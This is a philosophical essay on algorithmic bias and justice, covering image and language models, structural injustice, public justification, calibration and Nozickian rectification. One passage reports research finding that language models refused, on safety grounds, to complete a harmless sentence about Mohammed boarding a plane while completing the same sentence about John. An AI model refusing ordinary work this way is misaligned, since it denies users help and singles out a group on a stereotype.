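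### Can respect be distributed?

A defender of distributive equality could reply that respect is also a good, so a just society should distribute it equally. Stereotypes would then be burdens that fall disproportionately on one group. Kong answers that esteem and standing are relationships between people, so they cannot be divided up. Young similarly thought that rights and opportunities concern what people can do more than what they have. Kong also argues that the demand for equal respect comes from the principle that people are moral equals, which is the relational principle.

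Neither answer seems decisive. A state can give everyone an equal right to vote without dividing anything up, and Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes. Distributive egalitarians can also say that they favour equal shares because people are moral equals.

Kong makes a better argument when she discusses attempts to fix image models. If demeaning portrayals are burdens to equalise, a developer can equalise them by demeaning more people. Suppose a model asked for pictures of shoplifters mostly shows poor South Asian women. Replacing half of them with rich white men evens out the numbers, but Kong thinks it distorts social reality and does little to improve how the model portrays South Asian women. This is the levelling-down problem again. A distributive theorist can avoid it by saying that nobody should be demeaned, but that standard no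 longer compares people's shares.

### Models that write and draw

Researchers had decisions in mind when they developed most of the links between types of bias and theories of justice. For example, when somebody applies for a loan, the bank approves or refuses it, and we can use a theory of justice to judge what the applicant was due. When someone asks a model for a picture of a chief executive, there is no applicant and no recorded outcome to show whether the picture is right.

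The types of data bias still help explain what such models produce. A shortage of female executives in the training pictures could be historical bias, or representation bias if photographers have neglected the women who run companies. Kong notes that image models often sexualise transgender people because their training data consist largely of sexualised pictures, and more varied pictures would help.

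The two main worldviews have counterparts here. Some researchers try to make a model's output show groups in equal numbers. Bansal and colleagues, for example, added a statement to the prompt that anyone can have the profession irrespective of gender. Others try to match an external benchmark, which is closer to "what you see is what you get". Equal representation would mean 50 women in every 100 pictures of chief executives, while proportional representation would mean 5, based on 2018 figures for large companies.

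Kong objects that both approaches treat a ranking of people as an imbalance in numbers. Suppose a model draws 50 male and 50 female executives, but 45 of the men are addressing a meeting and only 10 of the women are. The developers could count and equalise that too. But the men and women in the pictures will differ in countless ways, and most, such as how many wear glasses, don't matter. To decide which differences to count, the developers need some idea of what makes a person look inferior, which they can't get from a metric.

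Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean technology companies for stories involving an unsolved murder, a culprit, a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit, though the work was exploratory and Kong gives no counts. Making each nationality the culprit equally often seems a reasonable response, because much of the harm lies in the lopsided pattern. Even so, stories with a Canadian murderer and stories with a Pakistani murderer would not do the same damage if readers already associated only one of the two nationalities with crime.

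Other fixes have caused new problems. Chehbouni and colleagues, whom Kong cites, found that language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed one about John by having him fly to Hawaii. Removing violent completions had left the insulting association in place. After Google made its Gemini image model show more diverse people, the model generated an image of an Asian Nazi soldier. Mickel and colleagues found that language models' stories increasingly associated women with excellence and achievement. Kong thinks this association suggests that women who don't succeed have only themselves to blame. A distributive count of favourable words would record the same change as an improvement. Which interpretation is right depends on how readers understand the stories, which word counts alone can't show.

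### Injustice without a culprit

Young also influenced a broader criticism of fairness metrics. She argued that injustice can be structural, meaning that ordinary social processes expose large groups to domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. Many people contribute to this injustice by pursuing their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, so there may be nobody to blame.

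Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two. A technology giant's presence in her city pushes up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a loan, and the company's lending algorithm, which satisfies an equal-opportunity metric, grants her the maximum. On her wages, she will probably sink into debt. Kasirzadeh concludes that the fairness of the loan is largely irrelevant while the cause of the injustice remains.

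Part of Mandy's problem is distributive. Rents and wages affect how money is divided, and a lender that counted the harm of unaffordable debt would see that the loan was bad for her. The relational part is that a landlord and a company can decide whether she keeps her home without answering to her. But even that power depends on what people own, since the landlord would not have it if Mandy owned her home.

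Structural injustice also affects what counts as historical bias. On Young's account, a widow who pays late because childcare is expensive may suffer an injustice even if every employer, landlord and nursery she dealt with behaved acceptably. If injustice required a wrongdoer, she would only be unlucky. More of the gap between the bank's men and women would therefore count as historical bias on Young's account.

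Young thought that everyone who takes part in the social processes that produce injustice shares a responsibility to change them, though they may not deserve blame. How much each should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. Kasirzadeh applies this to the people who build and own algorithms. A bank that accepted this view might lobby for cheaper childcare as well as review its lending model. The four factors don't determine how much of either would be enough.

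### The risk of a neutral word

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, criticise Danks and London's neutral sense of "bias", which covers every deviation from a standard. They agree that people should specify which bias they mean and where it arises. But when the public calls for an end to algorithmic bias, it usually means racism, sexism and similar injustices. Edenberg and Wood worry that, because no system can be free of bias in the neutral sense, a company can dismiss these critics as if they were "calling for round squares".

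That danger is real, but dropping the neutral sense of "bias" would not remove it, because statisticians would still need a word for deviations. A critic can avoid it by naming the standard. For example, "the clerks treated men more leniently than women" is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding of statistics. Edenberg and Wood also see a risk in talking about justice instead, since a company could use endless disagreement over theories of justice as an excuse for inaction. They answer that reasonable theories agree on the clear cases, for example that racial discrimination is wrong.

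### The public justification argument

Three bioethicists agree that "bias" carries moral force but draw nearly the opposite lesson. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, think this force is a reason to use the word more sparingly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In laws, official guidelines and campaigns, someone who calls an algorithm biased is demanding that others fix it, limit its use or compensate its victims.
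2. People who back a moral demand with power or pressure may make it only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it.
3. The usual definitions of algorithmic bias assume an egalitarian theory of justice, and assume that any act that contributes to an unjust situation is itself wrong.
4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.
5. It is therefore wrong to impose those definitions on others in such settings.

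The argument does not cover philosophy seminars, or a chief executive who decides that her own company's model is too biased to use. It also counts a disagreement as reasonable only if both sides are morally motivated, have equally good evidence, and still disagree after reasoning flawlessly. Muralidharan and colleagues think some vaccine mandates pass this test because even libertarians object to imposing grave risks on others, whereas a demand that people convert to a religion does not pass.

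They support the fourth step with a case about software that screens patients for a diabetic eye disease. Human graders detect 90% of serious cases in every ethnic group. The software detects 97% in one group and 100% in everyone else. Everyone's prospects improve, but the software introduces a gap of three percentage points. A strict egalitarian objects to that gap, while a sufficientarian or a libertarian may see nothing wrong.

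Their counterexample to the assumption about contributing to injustice is Taylor Swift. Her success may be partly due to prejudice against performers who are not white, slim or heterosexual, and every ticket she sells widens the resulting inequality. Yet it seems absurd to say that she does wrong by selling tickets. They add that, on Young's own account, permissible acts can combine into an unjust structure. This doesn't refute Kasirzadeh, who wants companies to take responsibility for change whether or not they are to blame. But it does mean that showing an algorithm contributes to injustice isn't enough to show that its users act wrongly.

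### A definition that most theories could accept

Muralidharan and colleagues propose their own definition for these settings. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if three conditions hold:

- It is less accurate for that group than for others.
- Its use violates distributive justice even by the most permissive reasonable standard.
- Nobody can reasonably deny that the violation involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

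If the eye software detected only 89% of cases in the first group, it would qualify. Sufficientarians could say that those patients were getting less than the accepted standard of care. Libertarians could say that doctors were deceiving patients who expected that standard. Utilitarians could point out that the hospital would do better to use the software for everyone else and keep human graders for the first group.

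The accuracy condition in Muralidharan and colleagues' definition of bias can miss unequal harm. If a lending model is wrong about 10 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, but gives those men loans they don't deserve and refuses those women loans they do, it is equally accurate for both sexes. By this definition it isn't biased against women, whatever theory of justice one holds. Muralidharan and colleagues could fix this by comparing harmful errors instead of overall accuracy. The definition is harder to apply to a text model that demeans a group, because a story about a murderer is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

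The definition also gives very different results for different types of data bias. The clerks' leniency is unjust under most theories of justice, and Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that a libertarian who saw nothing wrong with such discrimination would be reasonable. Historical bias often won't meet the definition. In their example, a bank's model approves fewer members of an ethnic minority because discrimination in schools, housing and work has left them with lower incomes and weaker credit histories. The model predicts repayment correctly, so even someone who regretted the discrimination could deny that the bank had done wrong. The algorithm that used health costs to choose patients for extra care falls between these two cases. It was less accurate about Black patients' needs, but the programme offered help beyond ordinary care, so it is unclear whether anyone fell below a minimum common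 to all reasonable theories.

### Whose power needs justifying?

The second step of the argument is the most doubtful. Edenberg and Wood also use public justification, but in Rawls's version. Rawls asked those who use state power to give reasons that appeal to values such as freedom, equality and fairness, but he did not expect everyone to accept every law. A regulator could meet that standard by saying that the bank's model denies people a fair chance, even if some reasonable people would reject the conclusion. Muralidharan and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which any reasonable disagreement about the demand itself rules it out.

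Muralidharan and colleagues' rule may also fail its own test. If a government told its regulators never to call the bank's model biased, it would be imposing a contested theory about when people may make moral demands. Muralidharan and colleagues could reply that silence imposes nothing on anyone, but it leaves applicants subject to the bank, which also exercises power over them. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) argues that organisations owe the people they judge a justification in terms of public reason. If the bank can refuse loans without such a justification, but its critics need one before they complain, the bank is in a stronger position than its critics.

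In *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, Benton argues against Binns that public reason is not ultimately what is needed, and calls for an audit of the moral assumptions built into the societies that make and use algorithms. Muralidharan and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their test concerns people who reason flawlessly, not the actual public. But real officials would have to decide which views pass the test, and they could reintroduce society's prejudices.

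### Calibration without a theory of justice

Calibration might seem acceptable to people with very different theories of justice, because it requires only that scores match actual rates in every group. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria, including calibration, and argues that none of the other ten is necessary for a fair prediction.

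He imagines giving people coins at random. Each coin has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Each person then goes into one of two rooms at random. By chance, room A gets 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B gets 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. The table is based on the assumption that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

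| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People for whom the predictor says heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads that it predicts correctly | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails that it wrongly predicts as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that prove right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Demographic parity and separation both fail, although the rooms have equal base rates. Sufficiency also fails for the yes-or-no predictions, since 75% of the predictions of heads are correct in room A and 60% in room B. These criteria fail because room B contains more people whose coins have close to a 50% chance of landing heads, and nobody can predict those flips well. The risk scores are still calibrated, and it is hard to see how the predictor could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

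Hedden calls calibration plausibly necessary for fairness but probably not sufficient, because fairness may also restrict how an algorithm works internally, for example by ruling out the use of protected attributes. He also allows that failing another criterion can be evidence of unfairness. If a calibrated model has unjust effects, he thinks the fault and the best remedy may both lie in society or in how people use the predictions. For example, a city worried that a congestion charge will hurt poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their income tax.

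Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example is a special case. We can measure a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly to measure how likely that person is to commit a crime, so it has to rely on data about other people. Viganò and colleagues think this matters morally because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. A fairness criterion might therefore be necessary for defendants even if it is unnecessary for coins.

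A second version of Hedden's example weakens this reply. He takes any well-calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts reoffending, and again assigns people to rooms at random. The algorithm could rely entirely on data about other people and still not be unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. Lazar and Stone's objection still applies, though, because room membership, unlike race or sex, doesn't shape people's lives.

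Other critics question whether calibration deserves its special status. Its defenders say that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups. She imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among white people with that score, 80% have the predicted outcome, and the rate is the same for Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race doesn't show which of these rates to use for Emily.

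Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating scores for more groups reduces the problem, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. The bank faces the same problem if it knows only its applicants' sex. It can assign every woman a 70% chance of repaying on time, which is correct for women as a whole, but a woman who isn't a single parent has an 83% chance. Calibrated scores do mean the same thing for groups on average, as a defender could reply, but that gives this woman little reassurance.

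Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias, so it is unclear why algorithms should be judged differently. The handbook chapter *Fairness* accepts that calibration captures a compelling idea of fairness, but holds that this kind of fairness has no value unless a society's background institutions are just. Where they are unjust, the chapter gives priority to other values of justice and suggests replacing cut-offs with weighted lotteries.

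### Nozick on past injustice

People who reject egalitarianism can still object to some accurate records. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian Robert Nozick held that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received through just transfers, and that past violations of others' rights call for rectification. This means estimating what would have happened without the injustice and moving holdings towards that result.

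Suppose officials once seized the farms of families in one region. Today 60 of every 100 borrowers descended from those families repay on time, compared with 80 of every 100 other borrowers. The best estimate is that 75 would have repaid on time if the families had kept their land, and that the remaining five points of the gap come from the region's poor soil. Nozick could condemn the 15 points that result from theft, although the records are accurate and he does not object to inequality as such. A luck egalitarian would probably object to the whole 20-point gap, since the borrowers did not choose the soil.

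This gives a non-egalitarian a way to identify historical bias without assuming that the groups started out equal. Like Bothmann and colleagues' method, it compares the real world with a fictitious one, but it removes only the effects of rights violations and keeps the other effects of group membership. It therefore covers fewer cases. A woman who left a violent husband has a claim to rectification because he used force against her, but a widow with the same payment record has no such claim. Women whose employers preferred to hire men also have no claim if those employers were acting within their rights.

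Muralidharan and colleagues use libertarian accounts of historical injustice to show that libertarians can object to some algorithms that treat people alike but affect groups differently. They note that some present wealth in the United States comes from slavery, racist intimidation and laws that kept Black people out of markets. If an algorithm favours people because they hold such wealth, a libertarian can regard the resulting inequality as unjust too.

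It is less clear that the libertarian has a complaint against the lender, because the families' claim is against whoever seized or now holds their land. A bank that had no part in the seizure could use the accurate repayment records and owe the families nothing, while a bank that owned one of the farms might have to return it. The remedy is restitution, and applying a fairness metric would be a poor substitute because some of the compensation would go to people whose families lost nothing.

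Restitution requires knowing who took what from whom, which may be impossible after several generations. Nozick suggested that a society in that position might, as a rough rule, make its worst-off group as well off as possible, since victims of injustice are more likely to be in that group. A libertarian who followed this suggestion could support much the same policies as a follower of Rawls until the past injustices had been rectified.
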